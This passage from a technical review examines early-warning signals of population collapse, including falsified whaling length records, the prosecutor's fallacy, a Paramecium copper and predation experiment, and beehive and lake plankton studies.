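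The earliest warnings also came before most of the heaviest modern hunting, which Whitehead and Shin date to 1950–1970. Sperm whale catches peaked in the 1960s and had fallen below 500 a year by about 1983. The collapse could be dated to any year in between, so a warning 40 years earlier would fall between the 1920s and about 1943. Warnings that early may have been a response to lighter hunting in previous decades, or to a change in where the ships went, but they can't have been a response to stress that had not yet begun. The same is true of the warnings that came before the first ration cut in the *Didinium* experiment.

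### The objections

In *Whaling catch data are not reliable for analyzing body size shifts*, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2018) accepted that over-hunting probably reduced the average length of whales, but argued that the catch records could not be used to show this for at least two of the four species.

The IWC prohibited killing sperm whales shorter than 11.6 metres, a length that few females reach. The Soviet Union, which whaled illegally in secret from 1948, sent the IWC false lengths and sexes to hide its undersized catches. Internal Soviet reports recorded the true figures, which became available in the 1990s, and Ivashchenko and Clapham used them to check the Japanese records. In the North Pacific in 1968 and 1969, 6.6% of the females that Soviet fleets killed were of legal size, while Japanese fleets reported that 97.3% of theirs were.

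*Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) reports the same pattern in the Southern Hemisphere. Japan reported that 98.1% of the females it caught were of legal size, and that 88.5% of them were between 11.6 and 12.0 metres long. After independent observers joined the factory ships in 1972, the share that was of legal size under the old limit dropped to 9.1%.

The arrival of observers would make whales appear to shrink abruptly in the catch records. The share of females in Japanese catches with a reported length under 11.1 metres rose from 2% in 1960–1971 to 68% in 1972–1979, mainly because people measured the whales more honestly. Before 1972, false reports that undersized whales met the legal minimum could have hidden real shrinking.

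Clements and colleagues noted that Soviet lengths were missing for the Southern Hemisphere, but not that those for the North Pacific were false. Clapham and Ivashchenko inferred that the analysis used these false lengths. The analysis can be partly defended because a running index uses only past data, so lengths falsified from 1948 onwards cannot have set off an alarm in 1940. They cast more doubt on the 4-metre fall and any later alarms than on the earliest alarms.

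Mature male sperm whales feed in cold waters near the poles, while the much smaller females and young mostly stay closer to the equator. Southern Hemisphere whalers gradually moved north from the ice edge, so their catch would have contained more small animals even if every record had been accurate.

Japanese records from the North Pacific show how quickly a change in the share of females can lower the mean length of a catch. The factory fleets reported catching 50 females in total from 1963 to 1965. They then began to move south, and the annual number rose from 166 in 1966 to 984 in 1969, about a third of that year's catch. If males average 15 metres and females 10.5 (illustrative figures), going from no females to one-third females lowers the mean by 1.5 metres, even if the whales themselves are no smaller.

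The mix of sexes is probably not the whole explanation. *Sizing ocean giants*, a study of size variation in large marine animals, analysed male and female sperm whales separately and found that both became shorter in most regions. It suggests two possible causes, heavy hunting of large individuals and a shift from large lone males to immature males and females. Some whales' sexes were recorded falsely, which makes the separate trends less reliable. According to the lead author, landed whales of the faster species at first got longer as hunting technology improved, and only later got shorter. The average length of the catch therefore depended partly on the whalers' equipment.

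In the early 1960s, whalers in the Southern Hemisphere switched from Antarctic blue whales to pygmy blue whales, a considerably smaller subspecies. Clements and colleagues did not separate the two subspecies. The switch would have deepened any decline in length during the 1960s, but it could not have caused a decline decades earlier.

Clapham and Ivashchenko pointed out that the reported fall in the length of Antarctic blue whales came after the population had been reduced to 1% of its former size, around 1960. If shrinking is an early warning, it should have appeared well before then. This is hard to reconcile with Hood's report that blue whales began to shrink a couple of decades before catches dropped. The dating may explain part of the conflict. Whalers who had nearly emptied the Antarctic could keep total catches up for a while by hunting pygmy blue whales elsewhere, so a collapse dated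 from catches would come later than the loss of the Antarctic population. Length could then fall before the recorded collapse but still too late to save the whales.

The length records are strongest for fin whales. Clapham and Ivashchenko cite an assessment that found Japanese lengths for Southern Hemisphere fin whales largely reliable, with some exceptions, but nobody had made such an assessment for sei whales. The Soviet Union also reported more fin and sei whales than it had caught, to cover up its catches of other species, so some of the North Pacific length records are fabricated.

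Clements, Blanchard and colleagues (2018) answered in the two-page *Reply to ‘Whaling catch data are not reliable’*. They thank Clapham and Trevor Branch, who had reviewed the criticism, "for bringing these issues to light" and for discussing them at length. The thanks show that they took the objections seriously, but not which ones they accepted.

### Four collapses and no control

Clements and colleagues first planned to simulate overharvesting, then realised that data might already exist from populations whose collapse was documented. They chose the whales because the stocks were known to have collapsed, which would be a problem even if the records were perfect.

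Boettiger and Hastings call the resulting mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, after reasoning errors in criminal trials. In *People v. Collins*, a California case, a mathematics instructor calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the offender's description. The lower courts convicted a man who matched, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. A low chance that an innocent person matches is different from a low chance that a matching person is innocent, since several people in a city of millions may fit the description.

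The whale records have the same gap. They can show how often a warning appears when a population is going to collapse. A manager who sees a warning needs to know how often a collapse follows:

P(collapse given warning) = T·b/(T·b + F·(1 − b))

Suppose 20% of hunted populations collapse and a warning precedes every collapse. If the false-positive rate is 10%, 71% of warnings are correct, but if it is 80%, only 24% are. Four species that all collapsed after a warning are equally consistent with either false-positive rate. They also leave the true-positive rate uncertain, since four successes out of four give a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 100%.

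A high value of F is plausible here. Hunters who prefer large whales will lower the average length at first, even if they take few enough for the population to last indefinitely. The average should then level off, but the initial decline may already have triggered a warning.

This study had no equivalent of the well-fed *Didinium* tubes, because a population that nobody hunts leaves no catch records. Any alarm in the four series came before a collapse, so none could count as false in the sense used for the tubes. The claim that adding body size reduces false alarms therefore needs other evidence. Minke whales might serve as a partial control, because scarcity contributed less to the fall in their catches than to the declines for blue, fin and sei whales. If minke lengths had also set off the alarm, the warnings in the other species would be weaker evidence of a coming collapse.

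Boettiger and Hastings focused mainly on populations that collapse by pure chance. A population far below its usual size tends to recover, so one that dies out anyway usually does so in a quick run of losses. Successive counts during such a run are similar to each other and far from the mean, which raises autocorrelation and variance as if recovery were slowing down.

John Drake, who had helped devise the composite index, argued that this pattern might be used to forecast chance collapses. In answer, Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, simulated a system with only one stable state, which has no other state to tip into:

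dX = −αX dt + σ dB

The first term pulls X back to zero and the second adds random shocks. With α = 5 and σ = 3.5, X has a standard deviation of 1.1. Boettiger and Hastings selected the rare runs in which X fell to −4, and both indicators tended to rise before the fall in these runs too. Both therefore tend to rise before any large fluctuation, whether or not a collapse follows.

Whalers killed nearly three million animals, so the stocks did not collapse by chance and this version of the fallacy matters little here. The missing false-positive rate is still a serious problem. In their 2019 work on cod, Clements and colleagues themselves wrote that studies of systems known to have collapsed are susceptible to the fallacy, and they used 300 simulated stocks that never recovered as controls.

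### Two signals from the same logbook

Clements and colleagues considered body size more reliable than abundance, which is a good reason to add it to an index. In whaling, however, the size limit gave crews a motive to falsify lengths in particular. Ivashchenko and Clapham quote a Japanese biologist who had worked on factory ships and thought the numbers and sexes were probably correct, but the lengths "certainly were" altered. The counts in those records may therefore have been more reliable than the lengths.

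Soviet officials falsified both the counts and the lengths of whales caught. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011), in *Soviet illegal whaling*, calculate that the Soviet Union killed at least 338,336 whales in the Antarctic but reported 185,778, leaving out 45% of the catch. One method was to record two or three small whales as one or two larger ones, so that the reported catch would match the amount of oil produced.

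This worked because fewer, longer whales could account for about the same amount of oil. If oil yield rises with the cube of length, three 10-metre whales give 3 × 10³ = 3,000 units, and two 11.6-metre whales give 2 × 11.6³ = 3,122, only 4% more. A true catch of 300 small whales could therefore be reported as 200 legal ones. If the practice then stopped, the reported catch would rise by 50% and the mean length would fall by 14%. The jump in catches would raise the coefficient of variation, and the fall in length would count as shrinking. Both would raise the composite index, even though the whale population had not changed.

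Shared errors of this kind remove much of the benefit of a second signal. Under the "both" rule, two independent alarms with false-positive rates of 10% gave a false warning in 1% of stable populations. Suppose each alarm still has a 10% false-positive rate, but a change in record-keeping sets off both in 5% of stable populations, and their other errors are independent. Both alarms are then wrong together in 5.3% of stable populations, about five times the rate an observer would expect by assuming independence. A shift in hunting grounds could have the same effect, since it changes both how many whales a fleet finds and how large they are.

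A second signal is most useful when it comes from a separate measurement. Clapham and Ivashchenko mention that low oil production per whale was a sign even during the whaling era that Japan and other countries were catching many undersized animals. Oil production could expose false lengths because it was measured separately. But Soviet officials knew about this check and adjusted their numbers to pass it, so the second measurement must also be one that the people who might falsify the first cannot alter. The surveys that Whitehead and Shin used meet that condition because observers counted living whales by sight and sound, without relying on whalers' reports.

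## The 2025 experiment: Paramecium under copper and under predation

An animal can change its behaviour faster than its body size, so behaviour might give an earlier warning. In *A predictive timeline of wildlife population collapse*, Cerini, Childs and Clements (2023) proposed that signs of stress appear in a predictable order, with behaviour first and population size last. They and two colleagues then tested the idea on *Paramecium caudatum*, the prey species in the starvation experiment. They slowly poisoned some populations with copper, released predators into others, and measured swimming speed as well as body size and numbers.

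### The proposed order

In *Timeline to collapse* (2024), a preprint version of the proposal, the three researchers describe four steps:

1. Individuals change their behaviour, in much less than a generation.
2. Their bodies change, usually by shrinking, within about a generation.
3. Birth and death rates change.
4. The population declines, which takes more than one generation to show.

When fish become scarce near a seabird colony, for example, the parents first fly further to find food. If the longer trips cost too much energy, the parents, the chicks or both lose weight, and later the colony raises fewer young. Each step protects the population for a while, and the next begins when that protection runs out. The proposal measures the protection that a behaviour gives as

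C = |B_s − B_x|

where B_s is the behaviour's average under stable conditions and B_x its average when the next step begins. Nobody can calculate C until the next step has begun, so it can't show how much room a population has left unless a similar population has already gone through the sequence.

The proposed order has exceptions, since a sudden disaster can destroy a population without any earlier sign, and the body may sometimes change first and then alter behaviour. Behaviour can also change in either direction, as hungry animals may travel further or rest to save energy. This flexibility is realistic, but it makes the proposal hard to refute unless researchers name the order in advance. For this experiment, they predicted that speed would change first, then length, then count-based warning signals and finally numbers. They did not measure births and deaths, so the proposal's third step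 remains untested.

### Thirty dishes

Cerini and colleagues put about 60 *Paramecium* into each of 30 small dishes and let them multiply for two weeks. Ten dishes then received copper, ten received five predatory flatworms each (*Stenostomum virginianum*), and ten received nothing. A robotic frame moved a microscope and camera from dish to dish to film each one for 12 seconds every three hours, about eight times per generation. Software tracked the moving cells and recorded their number, mean speed and mean length. A population counted as collapsed when it fell below 10% of what it had been after the first ten days.

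The flatworms went in all at once, whereas the copper built up over ten days. Each daily dose was 1.5 microlitres larger than the one before, so the total rose faster and faster. The first dose brought the water to 5% of a concentration that had killed a dense population in a preliminary test. If all the copper stayed in the water, the total after n doses was

5% × n(n + 1)/2

of that lethal level, which is 15% after two doses, 50% after four and 105% after six.

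Cerini and colleagues analyzed 27 of the 30 dishes. They left out one control population that collapsed for unknown reasons and two populations that survived the predators.

### The sequence under copper

All ten poisoned populations collapsed. Cerini and colleagues used two methods to date the changes that came before the collapse. The curve method fits one smooth curve to the poisoned dishes and another to the controls, and finds the last moment at which their 95% confidence bands overlap. The break method needs no controls and fits two straight lines, joined at a single break, to each dish's record. In a 2023 preprint, they had used only the curve method.

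The table gives times since the first dose, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Change | Curve method | Break method |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 73 h (65–78), 3.18 generations | 64 h (40–88), 2.78 generations |
| Length | 91 h (88–103), 3.96 generations | 72 h (56–87), 3.12 generations |
| Numbers | 111 h (98–114), 4.83 generations | 137 h (115–179), 5.95 generations |
| Collapse | 121 h, 5.34 generations | – |

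Under both methods, speed and length changed before population counts did. Only the curve method distinguishes which of the two changed first. In the break method, the whole interval for length lies inside the interval for speed, so either could have come first.

Even the curve method's intervals are too narrow for predicting a new population, because they come from resampling the average curve and leave out the differences between dishes.

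Changes can also become detectable in a different order from the one in which they begin. Suppose speed, length and numbers all start to fall at hour 60, by 1% an hour. If the confidence bands separate at a difference of 10% for speed, 30% for length and 50% for numbers, the method will date the changes to hours 70, 90 and 110. In the experiment, numbers did vary a lot between dishes, as three of the nine controls grew much denser than the rest. The order of detection is what matters to a manager, but it is weaker evidence for the theory that one change leads to the next.

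The lead times also depend on how quickly the researchers added copper, so a lead of "two generations" reflects the dosing schedule as much as it reflects *Paramecium*. If they gave one dose every 24 hours, speed diverged at about the fourth dose, when copper reached half the lethal level, and the populations collapsed 48 hours later, at about the sixth, when it passed that level. With two days between doses, the gap would have been roughly twice as long, provided the cells were responding to the total dose and not to the length of exposure.

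All the dates depend on hindsight, because the smooth curves use data from after the collapse as well as before it. An observer at hour 73 also could not have known that the bands would never overlap again. An alarm that used only the data available at the time would probably have come later.

### A decline dated after the collapse

The break method dates the change in numbers to hour 137, which is 16 hours after the curve method's date for the collapse. This is probably because the numbers changed course twice. They held up at first, then fell steeply, then stayed near zero until recording ended at hour 220. A model with only one break can't represent both the start and the end of the fall.

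Suppose, as an invented example, that a population stays constant until hour 90, falls in a straight line to zero at hour 125 and stays there until hour 220. The best-fitting single break comes at about hour 163, some 38 hours after the population reaches zero. If the population instead declined steadily from the first dose to hour 125, the break would be at exactly hour 125. The real populations probably behaved somewhere between these two cases, which is consistent with a break at 137 hours.

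By the break method, speed changed 3.17 generations before population numbers did, and length 2.83 generations before. If the break in numbers marks the end of the fall, both figures overstate how much warning the traits gave of its start. The breaks for speed and length are ambiguous too, because both measures levelled off after falling. The curve method gives shorter leads of 1.65 generations for speed and 0.87 for length.

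### How far speed led the counts

The collapse came at hour 121. The coefficient of variation of the counts diverged from the controls at about hour 95, which was 26 hours, or 1.13 generations, earlier. Speed had changed 22 hours before that, which supports the claim that behaviour added about one generation of warning.

Length had changed only about four hours earlier, little more than the three hours between films. The interval for length, 88 to 103 hours, includes hour 95, so the experiment doesn't show that body size gave an earlier warning than the counts. The four-hour difference is also approximate, because Cerini and colleagues timed the coefficient of variation backwards from each dish's collapse but length forwards from the first dose.

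The counts were also at a disadvantage compared with speed and length, which had a new value every three hours. Each value of the counts' coefficient of variation came from a moving window covering half of the record, so older data from calmer periods diluted any change. A shorter window might have given an earlier but noisier signal.

On the other hand, the clear signal from the coefficient of variation may not have been an early warning. The other two count-based statistics, standard deviation and autocorrelation, gave no clear signal, although both should rise if recovery is slowing. If each of the three statistics had an independent 5% chance of a false signal, at least one would give a false signal 14% of the time.

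A falling trend inside the window can also raise the coefficient of variation. For example, 20 counts with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 have a coefficient of 0.10. If the expected values of the last five counts fall to 95, 90, 85, 80 and 75 while the scatter stays the same, the coefficient rises to 0.13. Cerini and colleagues describe removing the daily cycle from the counts but not the trend, so the signal at hour 95 may have been the start of the decline.

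The researchers topped up the dishes with distilled water every day, which stirred up resting cells. The software does not track motionless cells, so the count jumped each time. If copper made more cells stop moving, the count would fall even if none had died, and the daily jumps might grow and add to the variation in the count. Cerini and colleagues checked films by eye and found that the counts closely matched the visible cells, so this effect was probably small. It would also have made numbers seem to change too early, so it can't explain why speed changed first. But speed, length and numbers all came from the same films and software, so, like the whalers' counts and lengths, they are not fully separate measurements.

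### No sequence under predation

In the dishes with flatworms, *Paramecium* numbers began to fall immediately and differed clearly from the controls after 72 hours (64–78), or 3.14 generations. Neither speed nor length showed a clear change. This was unexpected because earlier experiments had found that *Paramecium* swims more slowly and becomes rounder when it detects chemicals from *Stenostomum*.

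Cerini and colleagues suggest that there were too many predators in too small a space for the cells to respond usefully. They conclude that the sequence is best suited to stress that builds gradually. The experiment can't establish this, because the two treatments differed in the kind of stress as well as its speed. Adding all the copper at once to some dishes, and the flatworms one at a time to others, would have separated the two explanations.

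Lack of time also seems a doubtful explanation. In preliminary tests, five flatworms took about a week to wipe out a population, while copper took five days, so the cells under predation had at least as long to change. A better explanation may be that predators remove individuals without starving the survivors, who then have more bacteria to eat. In the six-species simulations, average size was similarly a poor warning of collapse when individuals were harvested regardless of their traits.

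In the predator dishes, the coefficient of variation diverged from the controls as soon as the flatworms went in. It was highly variable, and Cerini and colleagues do not consider it a clear pattern. Because the statistic is based on a long window, such an immediate difference could also reflect differences that existed before the predators arrived. If the predators did cause it, the count-based signal worked under the stress where both trait signals failed.

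An earlier experiment with the same species and camera system also did not find that behaviour changed first. In *Phenotypic response to different predator strategies can be mediated by temperature*, Cerini, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) exposed *Paramecium* to two other predators for 24 hours. Neither affected its swimming speed. With *Didinium*, the cells became more elongated after about eight hours at 15°C, but not at 25°C. The experiment lasted only about one generation and the populations were not collapsing, so it did not test the full sequence, but it does show that body shape can respond to a threat when speed does not.

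### Slow swimming without collapse

*Paramecium* can swim slowly for days without dying. In *Measurements of the swimming speeds of motile microorganisms using object tracking*, Shunmugam, Subramanian and Fernandez (2021) put a related species, *Paramecium aurelia*, into water with five different pollutants. In copper sulphate at half the legal limit for drinking water, average speed dropped at once to 59% of normal. The cells then swam at a steady, slow speed and were still alive after 48 hours. Above the limit, copper killed them within two days.

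The survivors in all five pollutants swam at about the same speed, 0.71 millimetres per second compared with 1.86 in clean water. Low speed was therefore a good sign of pollution, but the survivors' speed did not show how close the dose was to lethal. Two days is too short to tell whether these cells could have sustained a population.

Copper interferes with feeding in ciliates, and Cerini and colleagues think their cells slowed down because they were short of energy. But Shunmugam and colleagues saw the slowdown in three-minute recordings made straight after mixing, which is too soon for hunger. Copper may instead impair swimming directly. If so, slow swimming would be a symptom of poisoning, whereas the 2023 proposal treats a change in behaviour as an individual's first attempt to cope.

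The response may differ even within a species. Koné, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *The phenotypic and demographic response*, exposed six strains of another ciliate, *Tetrahymena thermophila*, to four levels of copper at three temperatures. The effects on numbers, size and speed varied strongly between strains and also changed with temperature, so a speed threshold that works for one laboratory stock could easily fail for another. They measured these traits only at the start and after four days, so their data can't show which changed first.

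Like the starvation experiment, the copper treatment had no populations that were stressed but survived, so a signal that detected only copper would have separated the poisoned dishes from the controls perfectly. Holding some dishes at half the lethal copper level would have provided stressed survivors for comparison.

The two populations that survived the flatworms came closest to providing such a comparison. Cerini and colleagues excluded them to avoid mixing changes that precede a collapse with changes in populations that are adapting. That makes sense for describing how collapses unfold, but a warning has to distinguish between those two situations. Boettiger and Hastings had cautioned against selecting cases by their outcome. The exclusion can't have inflated the trait signals here, since the remaining predator dishes showed none, but it removed two of the most informative populations.

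### What the experiment did not score

Cerini and colleagues did not combine speed, length and the count-based statistics into a composite index, so the experiment shows when each measure changed but not whether a combination would have been a more reliable warning than speed alone. It also gives no true- or false-positive rates. The curve method compares the averages of two groups, so it gives one date per treatment rather than a result for each dish.

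Scoring each dish in the copper experiment would have given only rough estimates of the two rates. Even if alarms had occurred in all ten poisoned dishes and none of the nine controls, the true-positive rate could have been as low as 69% and the false-positive rate as high as 34%.

A study of honeybees shows why this kind of scoring matters. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) analysed ten colonies in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors logged the temperature of each hive every 20 minutes. Bees keep their hive near 35°C in summer, so its temperature partly reflects their collective behaviour.

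Variance and autocorrelation often rose before the collapses, as theory predicts, but they often rose in the healthy colonies too. The area under the curve was 0.53 for variance and 0.38 for autocorrelation, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A fall in mean temperature did best, at 0.66. With five colonies in each group, each counted once, chance alone gives the area under the curve a standard deviation of about 0.19, so even the 0.66 could be due to chance.

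Proverbio and colleagues also looked for the mean temperature threshold that best separated the two groups. At that threshold, the alarm eventually went off in all ten colonies. Hives cool down in autumn whether or not the bees are in trouble. The test was also fairly easy, because the surviving colonies had almost no mites. Surviving colonies with many mites would have been even harder to tell apart from those that did not survive.

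### Can the order confirm a warning?

Cerini and colleagues argue that the sequence of changes is a useful check, because each measure can mislead by itself. Swimming speed dropped, then seemed to level off before the population fell. Someone watching only speed might have concluded that the cells had adapted, but the later fall in length would have corrected that impression. They expect false alarms to be rarer when speed, length and the coefficient of variation change one after another.

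The argument is strong against random false alarms. If each of the three signals appears by chance in 20% of stable populations, independently of the others, all three will appear in 0.8% of them. They will appear in the predicted order in only 0.13%, because three signals can occur in six orders.

It is much weaker when a real stress causes the signals but the population survives. Behaviour can change within hours and body size takes longer, so speed should change before length in any population under enough stress to affect both. The order would be the same whether the population survived or collapsed.

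Suppose 20% of stressed populations collapse, and that speed falls in all of them, whatever their fate. Length then falls in 90% of those that will collapse and in 50% of the survivors. After both signals, the probability of collapse is

0.2 × 0.9/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 31%

If speed always changes first, knowing the order leaves this figure at 31%. A third signal that appears independently in 80% of the collapsing populations and 20% of the survivors would raise it to 64%. The increase depends on survivors rarely showing the signal, and an experiment can measure that rate only if some stressed populations survive. The proposal accepts that a population may go through the first three steps and then stabilise at a lower level.

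Waiting for confirmation also shortens the warning. By the curve method, speed alone gave 48 hours' notice of the collapse. Waiting for length as well would have left 30 hours, waiting for the coefficient of variation would have left 26, and waiting for a clear fall in numbers would have left 10. An observer has to act on speed alone to get the extra generation of warning, and so gives up any protection against false alarms that the later signals offer. Cerini and colleagues suggest searching for the cause when behaviour changes and acting when body size changes. Under copper, that would have left 18 hours to find the pollutant and another 20 to remove it before numbers clearly fell.

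## Tests in lakes, fruit flies and wild animals

In the starvation and copper experiments, the researchers chose the stress and controlled how fast it grew. People who monitor lakes or seabird colonies often don't know what is causing the stress or whether a collapse is coming. When a warning signal fails in these conditions, there may have been no approaching bifurcation to slow recovery. Alternatively, the data may have been too short, sparse or noisy to show a signal that was there, or the measured trait may not respond to that particular stress. Better records help only if the data were the problem.

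The theory of critical slowing down does not cover two kinds of tipping that happen without crossing a bifurcation. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes both. A random shock can push a system from one stable state to another while conditions stay the same, or conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up. In the paper's example of the second kind, a simple climate model keeps up when conditions change at a rate of 0.16 (in the model's units) but tips at 0.18.

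### Warnings in long-term counts

*Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?* (Burthe, Henrys and colleagues, 2016) provides a baseline for warning signals based on population counts. The researchers examined 126 series of counts from Cumbrian lakes, Loch Leven in Scotland and the North Sea, averaging 39 years and covering 55 kinds of organism, from plankton to seabirds. They looked for turning points, where a population's smoothed trend changed between rising, falling and flat, and checked whether variance or autocorrelation had risen significantly in the ten years before. The percentages below are calculated from the numbers reported in the paper.

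| | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal followed by a turning point | 16 | 19 |
| Signal but no turning point | 90 | 72 |
| Turning point but no signal | 64 | 61 |
| Share of turning points with a signal beforehand | 20% | 24% |
| Share of signals followed by a turning point | 15% | 21% |

Even these low detection rates may be due to chance. Variance changed significantly 161 times in 4,926 years of records. If those changes had occurred at random, about 28% of ten-year periods would have contained at least one, but only 20% of turning points followed a signal. For autocorrelation, the rate expected by chance and the observed rate were both 24%. Burthe and colleagues also compared the timing of signals with randomly placed turning points. They found a significant link in two of the 35 series that had turning points, about as many as chance alone would produce.

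Many of the turning points were probably unrelated to a bifurcation. Only 21%, or about 17, marked the start of a decline from a stable level. The rest included some populations that levelled off after growing and others that began to recover. Burthe and colleagues argue that, in theory, variance and autocorrelation should rise before gentle transitions as well as catastrophic ones. That is true of a smooth transcritical bifurcation, but a population trend can also change because of the weather or food supply, with no loss of stability.

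Poor data could explain the result as well as the absence of a bifurcation could. Burthe and colleagues calculated each indicator in a moving window covering a quarter of the record. For a seabird colony counted once a year for 39 years, each window holds about ten counts. A variance estimated from so few counts has a relative error of 47%, even if the counts are independent. The two indicators also gave different classifications for 43% of the series, although slowing down should raise both.

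Gsell (2016) reduced the ambiguity by choosing transitions that were already well understood. The study tested four common indicators on long records from five freshwater ecosystems that had changed suddenly and persistently. According to the university magazine Resource (2017), signals appeared before some of the transitions but were ambiguous, and Gsell attributed part of the difficulty to sampling only once every week or two. This suggests that the data were partly responsible for the unclear results, although knowing what caused a sudden change doesn't prove that it involved a bifurcation. Marten Scheffer, who led the 2009 review of warning signals, told the magazine that a shift can never be predicted because chance plays a part. He preferred to call the signals "indicators of resilience".

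### Plankton in nine lakes

In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) first tried to establish which lakes had crossed a fold bifurcation, then tested the warnings. They used long plankton records from nine lakes in Europe, North America, Japan and Israel, and considered phytoplankton (microscopic algae) and zooplankton (the tiny animals that eat them) separately.

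To count as a critical transition, a change had to include an abrupt break in plankton numbers over time and a matching break when the numbers were plotted against temperature and nutrients. The numbers also had to cluster around two different levels, and the lake had to show signs of hysteresis, meaning that the same environmental conditions could go with either level, depending on the lake's history.

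Only four of the 18 plankton communities met these conditions: the phytoplankton of Lake Kinneret and Lake Washington, and the zooplankton of Lake Kasumigaura and Lake Monona. No lake met them for both phytoplankton and zooplankton. In Kinneret, for example, the phytoplankton went through an apparent critical transition, but the zooplankton that ate them did not. Several other communities changed abruptly but did not meet all the conditions.

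Under this classification, O'Brien and colleagues had 44 time series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. They compared three kinds of warning: single-series indicators, which follow one population at a time; multivariate indicators, which combine the series from a whole community; and EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained to recognise approaching transitions. They calculated the first two kinds with both a moving window of fixed length and an expanding window, which compares each new value with all earlier ones, as in the *Didinium* experiment.

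Multivariate indicators with an expanding window did best overall, classifying 59% of cases correctly in monthly data and 71% in yearly data. Single-series indicators with the same window classified 57% and 67% correctly. Combining the series added two to four percentage points, but the 95% intervals around these estimates are about 40 points wide. The type of window mattered much more. In yearly data, single-series indicators with a moving window classified only 29% of cases correctly.

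Overall accuracy is also misleading here, because a rule that never gave a warning would be right for 242 of the 286 series, or 85%. The table therefore gives the true- and false-positive rates for EWSNet and for eigenMAF, the indicator that O'Brien and colleagues found most dependable across both kinds of series. EigenMAF is based on the mixture of populations with the strongest autocorrelation. The net scores are calculated from the published rates.

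| Method | Data | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eigenMAF | Monthly | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| eigenMAF | Yearly | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| EWSNet, unscaled | Monthly | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| EWSNet, unscaled | Yearly | 0.88 | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| EWSNet, scaled | Monthly | 0.12 | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| EWSNet, scaled | Yearly | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The two versions of EWSNet differ in whether their training data was rescaled. One version gave a warning for nearly every lake series and the other for hardly any, so neither could distinguish the series that needed a warning from those that didn't. The model's developers advise adapting it to each lake, which O'Brien and colleagues did not do, so the result is weak evidence of how a tailored model could perform. For comparison, the best index in the *Didinium* tubes had a pooled net score of about 0.5.

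Composite indices of the kind Drake and Griffen devised also did worse than in the laboratory. They usually gave no warning when no critical transition was coming, but they detected only about half of the transitions that did come. All of them used only counts, so the study tests adding count-based signals together under field conditions, but does not show whether including the size of the plankton would have helped.

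Even these scores are probably optimistic. Ecologists usually remove trends and seasonal cycles from a series before they calculate indicators, and they can do this in many ways. For each method, O'Brien and colleagues chose the treatment that gave the most correct predictions in the lakes that went through a transition, then compared the methods on the same lakes. They describe this as a best-case test. Someone watching a lake before its first transition could not tune the method this way.

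O'Brien and colleagues conclude that ecologists should rely less on the concept of critical transitions, because so few of the lakes seem to have had one. The lack of a bifurcation may well explain why earlier studies, including one by Burthe and colleagues, found so few signals before abrupt changes. But it can't explain the low scores in the lake study, where an abrupt change without a bifurcation counted as a non-transition and a method was scored as correct if it gave no warning. The low scores came from missed critical transitions and false alarms, which must have other causes.

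Noisy data are one likely cause. Another is that the researchers tested many genera separately and assumed each represented its community, although some genera slow down much less than others before the same transition. The classification may also be wrong in places, because a steep but reversible response to nutrients can look almost the same as a fold bifurcation in field data. O'Brien and colleagues call their labels a "best guess".

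Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes consider shallow lakes the ecosystems with the strongest evidence for slowing down, because added nutrients gradually push them towards a bifurcation. Only two of the nine lakes, Kasumigaura and Loch Leven, had sampling depths of five metres or less. The poor average result is therefore compatible with useful signals in some shallow lakes, but a manager would need to understand a lake well enough to know that its signals were useful.

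### Why the hive temperatures failed

The beehive study by Proverbio and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that warning signals can fail even when a bifurcation is expected. Before analysing the ten Italian hives, they examined three mathematical models of a bee colony. In all three, a rising death rate among foragers leads to a transcritical bifurcation, so theory predicts slowing down before the colony dies.

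In models of this kind, the colony also shrinks visibly before it collapses. With the equation and settings that Proverbio and colleagues used for the simplest model, raising the foragers' death rate from 0.25 to 0.35 a day reduces the colony from about 7,400 bees to about 260. This helps explain why a falling mean temperature was a slightly better warning sign than variance or autocorrelation in the real hives.

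The slowing down was hard to detect even in simulations with simple, well-behaved noise. Proverbio and colleagues simulated the colony at ten different death rates and tested whether variance and autocorrelation rose from one rate to the next. With a year of data at each rate, they found no lasting significant signal, however often they sampled. Detecting the signals took about 1,600 days of data at each rate, or about 44 years in total, while mite infestations can kill a colony within one or two years.

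In the real data, fluctuations in hive temperature were already strongly autocorrelated, so a further rise was hard to detect. Temperature was also a poor substitute for the number of bees. In some hives it stayed steady from August to October while the colony shrank, and in others it fell while the colony held its size or grew. A shrinking colony may still be able to keep its hive warm for some time. Averaging the temperatures by day lowered the area under the curve for mean temperature to 0.57, from 0.66 with readings every 20 minutes.

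Proverbio and colleagues treat the five infested colonies as the collapsing group, but one of them, CR/12, survived. As the only stressed colony in the study to survive, it is the most useful test of whether a signal tracks collapse or only stress. With the 20-minute readings, the temperature alarm for CR/12 went off on 20 September, before those for two of the four colonies that did collapse. With daily averages, the alarm missed two of the four collapses and eventually went off in all six surviving colonies, giving a net score of −0.5.

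These results mainly support the explanation that the data were inadequate, because the records were too short and temperature was the wrong thing to measure. A missing bifurcation is less likely, since all three models have one. But the models can't rule out that the mites raised the death rate too quickly for slowing down to develop. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that even an unreliable alarm could be useful to beekeepers if it came a month early and led to preventive treatment. That depends on the cost of treating healthy hives, because most alarms would be false at the thresholds they tested.

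### Fruit flies that lose habitat in different seasons

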